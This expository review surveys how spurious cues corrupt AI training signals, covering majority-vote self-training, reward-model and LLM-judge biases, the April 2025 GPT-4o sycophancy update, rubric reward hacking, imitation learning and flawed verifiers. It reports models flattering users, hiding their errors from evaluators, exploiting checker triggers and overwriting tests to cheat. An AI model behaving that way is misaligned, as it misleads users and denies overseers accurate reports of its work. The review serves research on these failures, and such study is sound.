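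When He and colleagues trained a model on only 32 or 128 problems, its performance stayed stable for 600 steps, but with sets of 512 or more, performance collapsed. They also trained on 32 problems chosen because the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was correct, and agreement among the model's answers was approaching its maximum. Yet its scores on two separate sets of competition problems rose. This improvement is hard to explain if training only strengthened the model's existing answer to each problem.

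### Errors that cancel across a batch

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that a wrong majority answer does little harm unless many wrong answers push the model in the same direction. All problems in a batch change the same parameters, so the model's answers to each problem depend mostly on what it learns from the others. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, training on a given problem accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it.

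They tested this by computing the update that each reward would produce from exactly the same answers. The cosine between two updates measures their agreement. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Even two updates based on gold labels differ if they come from different problems, so Wilson and colleagues split the problems into halves and used the agreement between two gold updates as the standard. They then corrected for the noise that comes from sampling problems:

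$$c_\infty = \frac{\cos(\text{vote},\,\text{gold})}{\sqrt{\cos(\text{gold},\,\text{gold})\;\cos(\text{vote},\,\text{vote})}}$$

Each cosine compares updates from different halves, and $c_\infty$ estimates how well the two kinds of update would agree in an unlimited batch.

| Model | Gold with gold | Majority vote with gold | $c_\infty$ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988 to 1.006) |
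| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965 to 1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968 to 1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921 to 1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940 to 1.073) |

On all five models, the majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the gold update, within measurement error. The intervals rule out an angle of more than about 9° between the two updates for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, but allow up to 23° for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

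Results on individual problems support the explanation. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. The majority-vote update for the whole batch still raised the expected gold reward on 82% of them, and nearly all of the improvement came from training on other problems.

The kind of error in the labels matters more than the number of errors. Suppose a batch has 100 problems and each pushes the model one unit east, the right direction. In 36 of them the label is wrong, which adds a push of one unit north or south. If these extra pushes go north or south at random, they mostly cancel and leave about $\sqrt{36} = 6$ units, so the update is about 3° off course. If all 36 go north, it is 20° off. With 10,000 problems and the same share of wrong labels, random errors leave about 60 units against 10,000, which puts the update a third of a degree off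 course, while errors that all go north still put it 20° off.

Errors of the second kind are coherent errors. Wilson and colleagues call the sideways part of an update, divided by the length of the gold update, its misdirection $R_\perp$, and derive

$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}$$

Here $B$ is the number of problems in the batch, $\varepsilon$ is the share with a wrong label, and $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of the sideways errors and the gold pushes. The coherences $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how closely the errors and the gold pushes from different problems align, with 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. In the example, $s_e = s_g$ and $\rho_g = 1$. The formula then gives 0.06 when $\rho_e = 0$ and 0.36 when $\rho_e = 1$, the same ratios as before.

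As the batch grows, misdirection shrinks towards zero if $\rho_e$ is zero, whatever the share of wrong labels. Otherwise it approaches a floor:

$$R_\perp \longrightarrow \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}$$

Real gold pushes are much less coherent than those in the example, so the cancellation needs larger batches. Suppose $\rho_g = 0.02$, 30% of labels are wrong, errors and gold pushes are the same size, and the batch has 256 problems. Incoherent errors then turn the update by about 12°. Errors as coherent as the gold pushes turn it by about 19°, and would still turn it by 17° in an unlimited batch.

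For Qwen3-4B-Base, Wilson and colleagues measured a gold coherence of 0.022 on problems where the majority answer was right and 0.0066 where it was wrong. The coherence of the majority-vote errors was 0.0004 or less, about the same as for a random reward. The model's mistakes seem to have been specific to each problem, as they would be if it misread an exponent in one and dropped a minus sign in another.

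### Random flips and flips by a rule

Wilson and colleagues then corrupted gold labels on purpose. In one version they flipped the scores of randomly chosen answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If a score $r$ flips with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected value is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon\,(1-r) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,r$$

Subtracting the group average removes the constant $\varepsilon$, so the expected update keeps its direction but is multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. With 30% of the scores flipped, the expected update is 40% of its original size. At 50% it is zero, as with a random reward.

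In the other version, they flipped the same share of scores, but only those of the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones. The table gives $c_\infty$ for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Share of scores flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped by length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| About 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| About 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

The last figure for random flips is less certain because the updates had become noisy, but the contrast with the length rule is still very large. Under the length rule, brevity predicts reward, so every problem reinforces the same shortcut, and at 30% the update points slightly away from the gold direction.

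Other rewards fell in between. Rewarding the model's confidence, corrected for answer length, gave 0.969 on the same model but only 0.76 to 0.79 on the two Llama models. A reward model gave 0.982. These rewards favour the same kind of answer on every problem, which makes their errors more coherent than those of a majority vote.

Training can fail even when updates point the right way on average. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect rewards, also concludes that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. But it cites an experiment in which flipping the rewards on 30% of questions made Llama-3.1-8B collapse, although the calculation above predicts only slower learning. In the same experiment, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. The formula can't explain this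 difference between the models because it doesn't account for how well a model learns from small, noisy updates.

Wilson and colleagues' main comparison also leaves out problems on which all the answers were right or all were wrong, since gold labels produce no update there. A majority vote can still update the model on problems it never solves. When they included these problems for Qwen3-4B-Base, $c_\infty$ hardly changed, at 0.985, but misdirection in the actual batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. So on the hardest problems, the vote causes a lot of updating that gold labels would not.

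### Agreement at each step and divergence over a run

The formula for sharpening treats each problem separately, as if the model had its own parameters for it. Measurements by Wilson et al. show that this poorly describes a single update on a large batch. He et al. also found evidence against treating problems separately. They trained a model, one problem at a time, on six problems for which the highest-reward answers were mostly wrong, and the model began to correctly answer two other problems it had been getting wrong.

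The two studies also differ in length of training. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 26 steps and analysed the first 20, whereas the most stable run by He and colleagues collapsed at around step 1,000. Majority voting did well within those 20 steps. The majority answer became correct on 13 of the 66 hard problems outside the training set where it had been wrong, about three times the rate expected from resampling.

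But the majority-vote and gold-label runs were already diverging. On MATH-500, the accuracy of a vote among 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with gold labels. The gap between the majority-vote reward and true accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15 in the majority-vote run and stayed at about 0.09 to 0.10 in the gold-label run. The collapses that He and colleagues reported also began with reward rising faster than accuracy, but this majority-vote run was too short to show whether it would have collapsed too.

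Errors that barely affect any single step can add up over many steps. Their sum grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps (a power of 0.5) if they point in unrelated directions, and in proportion to the number of steps (a power of 1) if they share a direction. Wilson and colleagues found that, over nine steps, the sum grew as the number of steps to the power of 0.594. The power was 0.540 when they randomly reversed the errors and 0.762 for the gold updates. The errors therefore had a slight common direction, but the useful signal still grew faster.

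If those rates continued, majority voting would fall behind gold labels but not collapse. It would collapse only if the errors became more coherent later in training or the useful signal faded, both of which are plausible. Once a model has learned most of what it can from its correct votes, the easiest remaining way to increase the reward may be a habit that raises agreement on every problem, such as giving a default answer. Such a habit is a coherent error, and it grows with the batch just as the gold signal does. Nobody has yet measured how coherent the errors are while a model collapses, which would test this account directly.

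Batch size may also contribute. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Wilson and colleagues estimated that the part of the gold updates shared across problems outweighs the part specific to each problem only in batches of more than about 43. When He and colleagues compared datasets of different sizes, they trained the same model with batches of 32, so isolated errors would have cancelled less at each step. This can't be the main cause, though, because isolated errors should also cancel over many steps. In Wilson and colleagues' runs, doubling the batch size to 512 also didn't clearly close the gap to gold labels.

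One result fits their account less well. They expect trouble when a model sees the same problems repeatedly, because the same errors would accumulate. Yet He and colleagues' models remained stable when trained on the same 32 problems hundreds of times. He and colleagues think the model memorised these few answers without changing much else, and they measured a much smaller change in its overall behaviour than with 512 problems. Training may also have remained stable because a problem stops contributing once all the model's answers to it agree.

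The labels also have to be updated as the model changes. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues compared votes by the current model with votes by the original one. Their accuracy was similar, with the majority correct on 35% of problems for the current model and 33% for the original. But the current model's votes produced 98% of the gold update, while the original model's produced only 63%. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a set of self-generated labels will work.

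### Consistency training on a planted cue

In the mathematics experiments, the model's errors were mostly isolated at the start, but a model that has already learned a shortcut makes the same kind of error wherever the cue appears. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested whether training such a model to agree with itself would remove the shortcut or strengthen it.

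To plant a cue, researchers first trained open models on restaurant reviews in which the word "ambiance" went with sentiment scores of 3 or 4, and they reversed this relationship in the test. Then they applied seven kinds of consistency training, which rewards similar responses to related inputs or across repeated attempts. In five of these, the model produced new labels for other examples and learned from them. For instance, it might choose the most confident of three answers, revise its own draft, or keep only answers that stayed the same in different formats. The other two trained the model to respond to a prompt containing a misleading cue as it would to a plain one, by matching either its written answers or its internal activity.

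The five methods based on the model's own labels had no systematic effect on reliance on the planted shortcut, which fell in 50% of 173 runs and changed by less than 4 percentage points on average. Matching internal activity increased errors by an average of 9.5 points and matching written answers reduced them by 13.2, but neither result was statistically significant with 20 runs each.

Consistency training did change other planted faults. It made models less likely to exploit flaws in a task's scoring but more likely to agree with a user's wrong answer. This second fault, called sycophancy, decreased in only 25% of 174 runs. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses behaviour that varies between attempts and strengthens behaviour that is stable. The restaurant cue doesn't fully fit this explanation, because always reacting to "ambiance" in the same way should also count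 as stable behaviour.

A simpler possibility is that the model's labels for new reviews reflected the same shortcut, so training on them left its reliance on the word roughly unchanged. Because results varied widely between runs, an average near zero could also hide real effects in opposite directions. In either case, more consistent answers would not have shown a developer whether the model still relied on the word.

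## Language models trained on the approval of judges

When a model labels its own training data, no outside source corrects its recurring errors. Developers can add an outside check by having a judge, either a person or another model, compare the model's answers. But judges often see only the answers, so anything that makes an answer look good can raise its rating without making it true.

### How preferences become a reward

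Training produces far more answers than people could rate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers therefore collect a limited number of comparisons, in which an annotator picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and train a reward model to imitate those choices. The reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives the usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, for the probability that the annotator prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$:

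$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 0.5 gives 62%. Developers then train the language model to write answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model $\pi_0$. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, write the objective as

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

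where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's answers have changed and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. As in the formula for majority voting, the best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales.

This step can turn annotators' mild preference into something the model does almost every time. Suppose that annotators choose the more confident of two otherwise identical answers 62% of the time. An accurate reward model then scores the confident wording 0.5 higher. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the best solution multiplies the odds of that wording by $e^5$, or about 148. A model that sounded confident half of the time would now do so 99.3% of the time, whether or not it knew the answer. The reward model correctly learned what annotators approve of, but their approval is an imperfect proxy for truth.

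A reward model can also pick up cues that annotators never cared about. If the better answers in its training comparisons tended to be longer, the choices alone don't show whether annotators wanted length or the information that came with it. Lamparth and colleagues note that a larger sample doesn't remove this ambiguity.

### Rising scores and falling quality

Tracking true quality throughout training would require a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, and then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models.

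They tried reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks its favourite. With both methods, true quality rose and then fell while the smaller reward model's score kept rising. This is reward-model overoptimisation. If $d$ is the square root of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, true quality relative to the starting point followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

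where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. Best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = a/2b$ and has lost all its gains at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and has lost its gains about 2.7 times further out. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000, then tested it successfully with $n$ up to 60,000.

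Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model scored higher at the start, but its score peaked after about the same amount of change. Penalising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ had the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

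Ordinary noise in the scores doesn't explain the fall. Suppose each score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, which both follow bell curves with the same spread. Answers that score 2 points above average would then be only 1 point better on average, but expected quality would still rise with the score.

A spurious correlation between length and quality can cause the quality of answers to fall. Lengthening an answer from 50 words to 200 may add information the reader needs, while lengthening it from 200 to 800 may add only padding. If the comparisons used to train a reward model included no such padded answers, it may keep giving higher scores to longer answers. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in their survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, that training moves the language model towards answers increasingly unlike those the reward model was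 trained on. Training against a reward model therefore causes a distribution shift.

Because Gao and colleagues defined truth as another model's score, their curves show declining agreement with one judge, which might have relied on shortcuts too. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites earlier work that found the same rise and fall without a separate reward model, when developers trained a language model directly on preferences.

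### Length, confidence and agreement

Length is the best-known cue. Singhal and colleagues (2024) found that reward models often score long answers highly regardless of how helpful they are, and that training on those scores makes language models wordier.

Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested language models for sycophancy, in part by asking for feedback on a text and varying whether the user claimed to like it. They also showed that models trained on human preferences often prefer an answer that agrees with the user to a correct one. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that people became worse at spotting a language model's errors after the model had been trained this way. A model can earn the same reward by making fewer mistakes or by making its mistakes harder to see.

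Newer reward models still have some of these biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one that led a standard benchmark at the time. To measure the effect of confidence, they added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. All five models scored plainly stated wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

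To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a user's suggestion to the prompt, using only questions that each reward model got right without it.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

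Skywork-Qwen-0.6B abandoned a correct answer 16% of the time even when the user endorsed it (right-hand column), so some of its agreement with wrong suggestions may come from general instability. Instability can't explain much of the result for AllenAI-Llama-8B, which almost never rejected a right suggestion but accepted more than half of the wrong ones.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and four days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

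The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks user ratings probably amplified the problem because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations also made the sycophancy worse. The company presented this as an early assessment and described no experiment that separated the effects of the changes, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed.

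The checks before release had similar weaknesses. Automated tests mostly looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but the trial relied on ratings, preferences and usage, which flattery could improve just as it could improve the training reward. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

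OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user can give a thumbs-up long before finding out whether the advice was any good.

### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models as judges because they are cheaper and faster than people. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five of them on pairs of answers that deserved a tie, such as the same content with and without headings, bold type and lists. Each score below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the other one.

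| Judge | Preference for formatting | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for it isn't necessarily a bias. But on a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The order of the answers, a well-known problem with earlier judges, had almost no effect. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and most of the tests used about 50 pairs, so the results are more useful for deciding which biases to look for than for estimating how large they are now. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested judges of images and text, found that some still depended on the order.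 Length affected them even more, and they tended to favour their own answers.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, distinguish bias, where something irrelevant changes a judge's verdict, from mistakes a judge makes because it doesn't know which answer is right. They added twelve kinds of irrelevant cue to comparisons, such as a made-up reference book or a claim that 90% of people prefer one answer, and measured bias only where the judge had originally been right. They found significant biases in both reward models and judges that write out their verdicts.

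A judge's isolated mistakes may largely cancel out during training, but a preference for bold type is a systematic error because it rewards the same habit on every prompt.

### Removing one bias at a time

Developers who try to stop a model from rewarding a cue can easily overcorrect. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, penalised long answers instead. They sometimes scored a short wrong answer higher than a long correct one.

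Fein and colleagues' own repair works inside the reward model. They averaged its internal activity for long correct answers and for short correct ones, and took the difference as a direction $p$ that represents length. They then removed the part of each answer's activity $h$ that lies along this direction:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

where $p$ has length 1. This reduced the bias in either direction at little cost, with average accuracy on a general benchmark going from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to school mathematics problems, accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. Similar corrections worked for hedging and, in some reward models, for the order of answers. They didn't work well for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or had other costs.

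*Patterning in Practice* (2026) adjusted a reward model's training to reduce its biases. On the RM-Bench test, the model's accuracy rose from 42.0% to 54.3% on hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, but fell from 87.6% to 74.0% on easy pairs, where the better answer does. We would expect this if the original model had been getting many easy pairs right because of style.

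Correcting for one spurious cue can also make a model rely on another. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a reward model, with and without a penalty for length. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty must have caused both changes. They think the model shortened its answers by dropping expressions of doubt, which reward models score lower anyway. This explains the rise in confidence better than the loss of accuracy, which might also come from having less room to work out an answer.

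Testing a repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers can't show whether the repair succeeded, shifted the model to another cue, or overcorrected. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same test results are compatible with all three outcomes, depending on the language model that developers later train. To tell the outcomes apart, developers have to train a language model against the repaired reward model, or at least use the reward model to select answers, and then measure both true quality and the other cues. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs, and none came with all of this evidence.

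### Rubrics

Another approach replaces the single verdict with a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain. A judge marks each item, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the marks. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model this way on medical and science questions and had three stronger models recheck the marks.

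With a weak judge, the share of newly earned marks that all three models rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Even after training with the strong judge, the three models preferred the original model's medical answers on 78.4% of prompts when they didn't use the rubric, though they preferred the trained model's on 85.8% when they did. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. This is probably because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for including something and only 8.6% was for avoiding something.

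If every item adds points, a model can make up for missing an urgent referral with easy advice, such as drinking plenty of water. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead groups related items and gives points for a group only if the answer satisfies every item in it and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on medical questions. Coverage is the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training, and appropriateness is the score on criteria that doctors wrote and the researchers kept out of training.

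| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Rubric with items added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Rubric with grouped items | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the simple sum wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria. Shortening answers by 42% left appropriateness unchanged, so length alone wasn't the problem. Grouping helped, but the result was still well below the untrained model's. A language model applied the doctors' criteria, so the scores also depend on its judgement. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes a different correction, in which the penalty for breaking a rule about what to avoid is at least as large as the reward the answer could gain by including more.

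Rubrics make some biases easier to find. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a rubric-based reward model to the preferences of Gemma, a language model whose instructions discouraged sycophancy. The fitted weight for sycophancy was still positive. The researchers could see this weight and replace it with a penalty, which made ratings depend much less on whether users said they liked the text.

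### The defence of human judgement

Silver and Sutton would replace such judgements with measured outcomes, but many tasks have no suitable measurement. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a good answer to an open medical question has to be correct, complete, relevant and safe, and no simple test covers all four. For some tasks, a person's reaction is close to the outcome that matters. If a child says an explanation of tides made no sense, the explanation failed, at least for that child.

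Human judgement also exposed some of the failures above. Doctors' criteria showed that the medical model had become worse, and OpenAI's expert testers noticed that something was wrong with GPT-4o. The thumbs-up ratings came from people too, so when choosing between human judgement and measurement, it also matters how much time the judges have, what they know and what they can check.

A judge who can check sources is partly grounded. Suppose a model says that two medicines are safe together and cites a study. A judge who reads only the answer may be impressed by the citation, even if the model invented it, while one who looks up the study can compare the answer with a text that neither the judge nor the model controls. The study may be wrong, but the model can no longer win approval just by sounding authoritative. Most of the repairs described above change how a judge weighs an answer without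 giving the judge anything new to check it against.

Ratings are also partly grounded in the real world when judges see the consequences of an answer. A traveller who rates an itinerary after the trip knows whether the trains ran and the museum was open, although bad weather may still lower the rating. Such ratings arrive late, and many users never return to give them.

Careful checking is too slow for every answer, but developers could use it on a random sample to find out how far to trust quick approval. If quick judges approve 80% of answers and a careful check of 1,000 random ones finds that 70% are correct, the 70% estimate is accurate to within about 3 percentage points. Developers could then easily spot training that raised the approval rate but not the share of correct answers. This works only if the careful judges can find the errors. If training has made errors harder to see, as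 in Wen and colleagues' experiments, a judge may check every source the model cites and still miss a false claim that has no citation.

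## Training and testing against measurement of the world

A judge who looks up a source or rates an itinerary after the trip adds some outside facts to the training signal. Developers can also use such facts throughout, by letting a model act, run experiments or wait for events. Whether this removes a spurious correlation depends on three conditions.

The measurement must be independent of the model and its judge. Von Osten's tests of his horse were not independent, because he unknowingly supplied the answers. Measurement must also continue after training, since a correlation can break later, as the one between searches and flu did. Finally, it must cover cases in which the cue does not predict the core feature. The training pictures of stars and moons included no such cases, because position predicted shape in all of them.

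### Learning by acting

In imitation learning, a model learns a task from recordings of an expert, by predicting the expert's actions from what the expert could observe. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes how giving the model more information can make it worse. For example, a car's dashboard may have a light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the driver starts or stops braking in only one video frame out of 50, a model that brakes whenever the light is on will agree with the driver in about 98% of frames. When the model drives, the light stays off until the model brakes, so the model never brakes, even for a pedestrian.

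The car example is an illustration. The experiments used two simulated control tasks and three Atari games, and the researchers added the expert's previous action to some models' input, for example as a number on the screen. All the models predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings not used in training. But the models that could see the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, these models played worse even though they predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

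An earlier study that de Haan and colleagues cite tested models in a realistic driving simulator. A model that could see the car's recent path predicted held-out actions better than one that couldn't, but it drove only about half as far and had about twice as many collisions. Copying past actions is a likely explanation, though nobody tested it by removing only the information about past actions from the path.

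The proposed repair works out which parts of the input the model should use. Suppose the input has $n$ separate factors, such as the position of the ball and the number on the screen. Each may or may not influence the expert, which gives $2^n$ possible explanations. De Haan and colleagues train one network to act on any of them by hiding random sets of factors:

$$\pi_G(X) = f(X \odot G,\; G)$$

Here $X$ is the input and $G$ is a list of ones and zeros that determines which factors the network can see. The network then plays with different choices of $G$, and a linear regression estimates how much each factor changes the total score:

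$$R_G \approx b + \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k G_k$$

The final model uses the factors with positive weights $w_k$. With 30 factors there are about a billion explanations, but the regression estimates only 31 numbers.

After a few dozen rounds of play, this closed most of the gap on the two control tasks. In Pong and one other game, it did as well as a comparable model trained without the added number. The score is independent of the model and is available for as long as the model plays. The model's own play also creates situations, rare in the expert's recordings, in which the previous action no longer predicts the right one.

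De Haan and colleagues also tried asking the expert what to do in situations where the candidate explanations disagreed most. On the control tasks, this worked with few questions, but it failed on the Atari games, probably because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect proxy for scoring points. They didn't test either method on driving, where trying out a wrong explanation could cause a crash.

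Choosing the starting state is a less risky intervention, and it ensures that the expert's earlier actions can't have influenced that state. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, use this to decide which inputs to hide, without consulting an expert or measuring a reward. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the method never hides an input that influences the expert. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) reproduced the copying failure and found that a model that plans ahead while acting was much more robust to it.

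The problem also affects reward models. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which models learned the wrong reward from people's preferences, even when trained on many comparisons.

### Choosing which cases to label

In active learning, a model helps select the examples that an expert will label, usually those it is least certain about. The expert can keep providing labels that are independent of the model, but the model influences which examples they cover. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) shows why a model that predicts confidently from a spurious cue may never select the examples that would correct it.

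Suppose a bird classifier adds up evidence as log-odds, with positive numbers for "waterbird", and gives the background too much weight. For a waterbird in a wood, the body contributes +1 and the trees −4. The total is −3, so the model gives a 95% probability that the bird is a landbird, and the picture isn't sent for labelling. For a blurred waterbird on a misty lake, the body contributes +0.2 and the water +0.3, so the model gives only a 62% probability that the bird is a waterbird. This picture is sent for labelling, but the label confirms the prediction, and the model continues to give the background too much weight.

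The proposed remedy is to measure uncertainty for whole sources of data, such as a camera, a country or a hospital. In this example, an ordinary waterbird on water would score +5, which makes the model 99.3% confident. For a source full of waterbirds in woods, average confidence is about 95%, which is still too high for any bird to be selected for labeling individually. But the average entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, is almost five times as high as for waterbirds on water. The method requests labels from the source with the highest average uncertainty.

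The table gives the number of labels that each of four methods needed to reach a given accuracy. Accuracy is measured in the worst group for the coloured digits and at the worst hospital for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from five hospitals.

| Method of choosing images | Digits, 70% | Digits, 80% | Hospitals, 70% | Hospitals, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the most uncertain source | 106 | 427 | 21 | 66 |
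| Equally from every source | 360 | Not reached | 5 | 464 |
| The most uncertain images | 736 | Not reached | 48 | 370 |
| At random | Not reached | Not reached | 35 | Not reached |

The digit data suited the method because the researchers put all the images with the unusual colouring into one of four sources. The method's advantage shrank when they mixed the sources. The hospital result is more realistic, but the researchers varied each hospital's share of the data to make the task harder, and differences between hospitals don't necessarily come from a shortcut.

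The method also depends on the model using the core feature to some extent. If the model didn't use the bird's body at all, a waterbird in a wood would score −4 and one on a lake +4. Its confidence would be the same for both, so confidence wouldn't distinguish the two sources. Labelling a random sample from each source would be less efficient, but it wouldn't depend on the model's confidence.

### Tests and proofs

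Verifiable rewards don't depend on anyone's opinion of an output, but the program that checks the output can be wrong. It may accept wrong answers, at a rate $\rho^+$, or reject correct ones, at a rate $\rho^-$. If these errors are random, they shrink the useful part of the training signal, like the randomly flipped scores described earlier. Gupta and Joshi give the factor as

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

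One rule-based checker for MATH-500 accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, so $J$ is about 0.90. A language model used as a checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so $J$ is about 0.50. Random errors at these rates would mostly slow training, though they can also lower final accuracy when training time is limited. If $J$ is negative, training pushes the model towards wrong answers.

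The formula no longer applies when the model can cause the error. In one experiment, a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger was "Certainly" at the start of an answer, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half of the time. The damage depended on how much reward the trigger brought and how often the model produced it before training.

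| Error in the checker | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| Random wrong verdicts | Learning was usually slower, and some models collapsed |
| Rejecting correct answers in an unexpected form | Learning was slower and final accuracy lower |
| Weak tests that some wrong programs passed | The reward rose by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed |
| A judge that approved stock opening phrases | 94.26% of outputs became "Thought Process:" |
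| Tests that the model could overwrite | One model cheated 99.9% of the time and solved 1.2% of problems |

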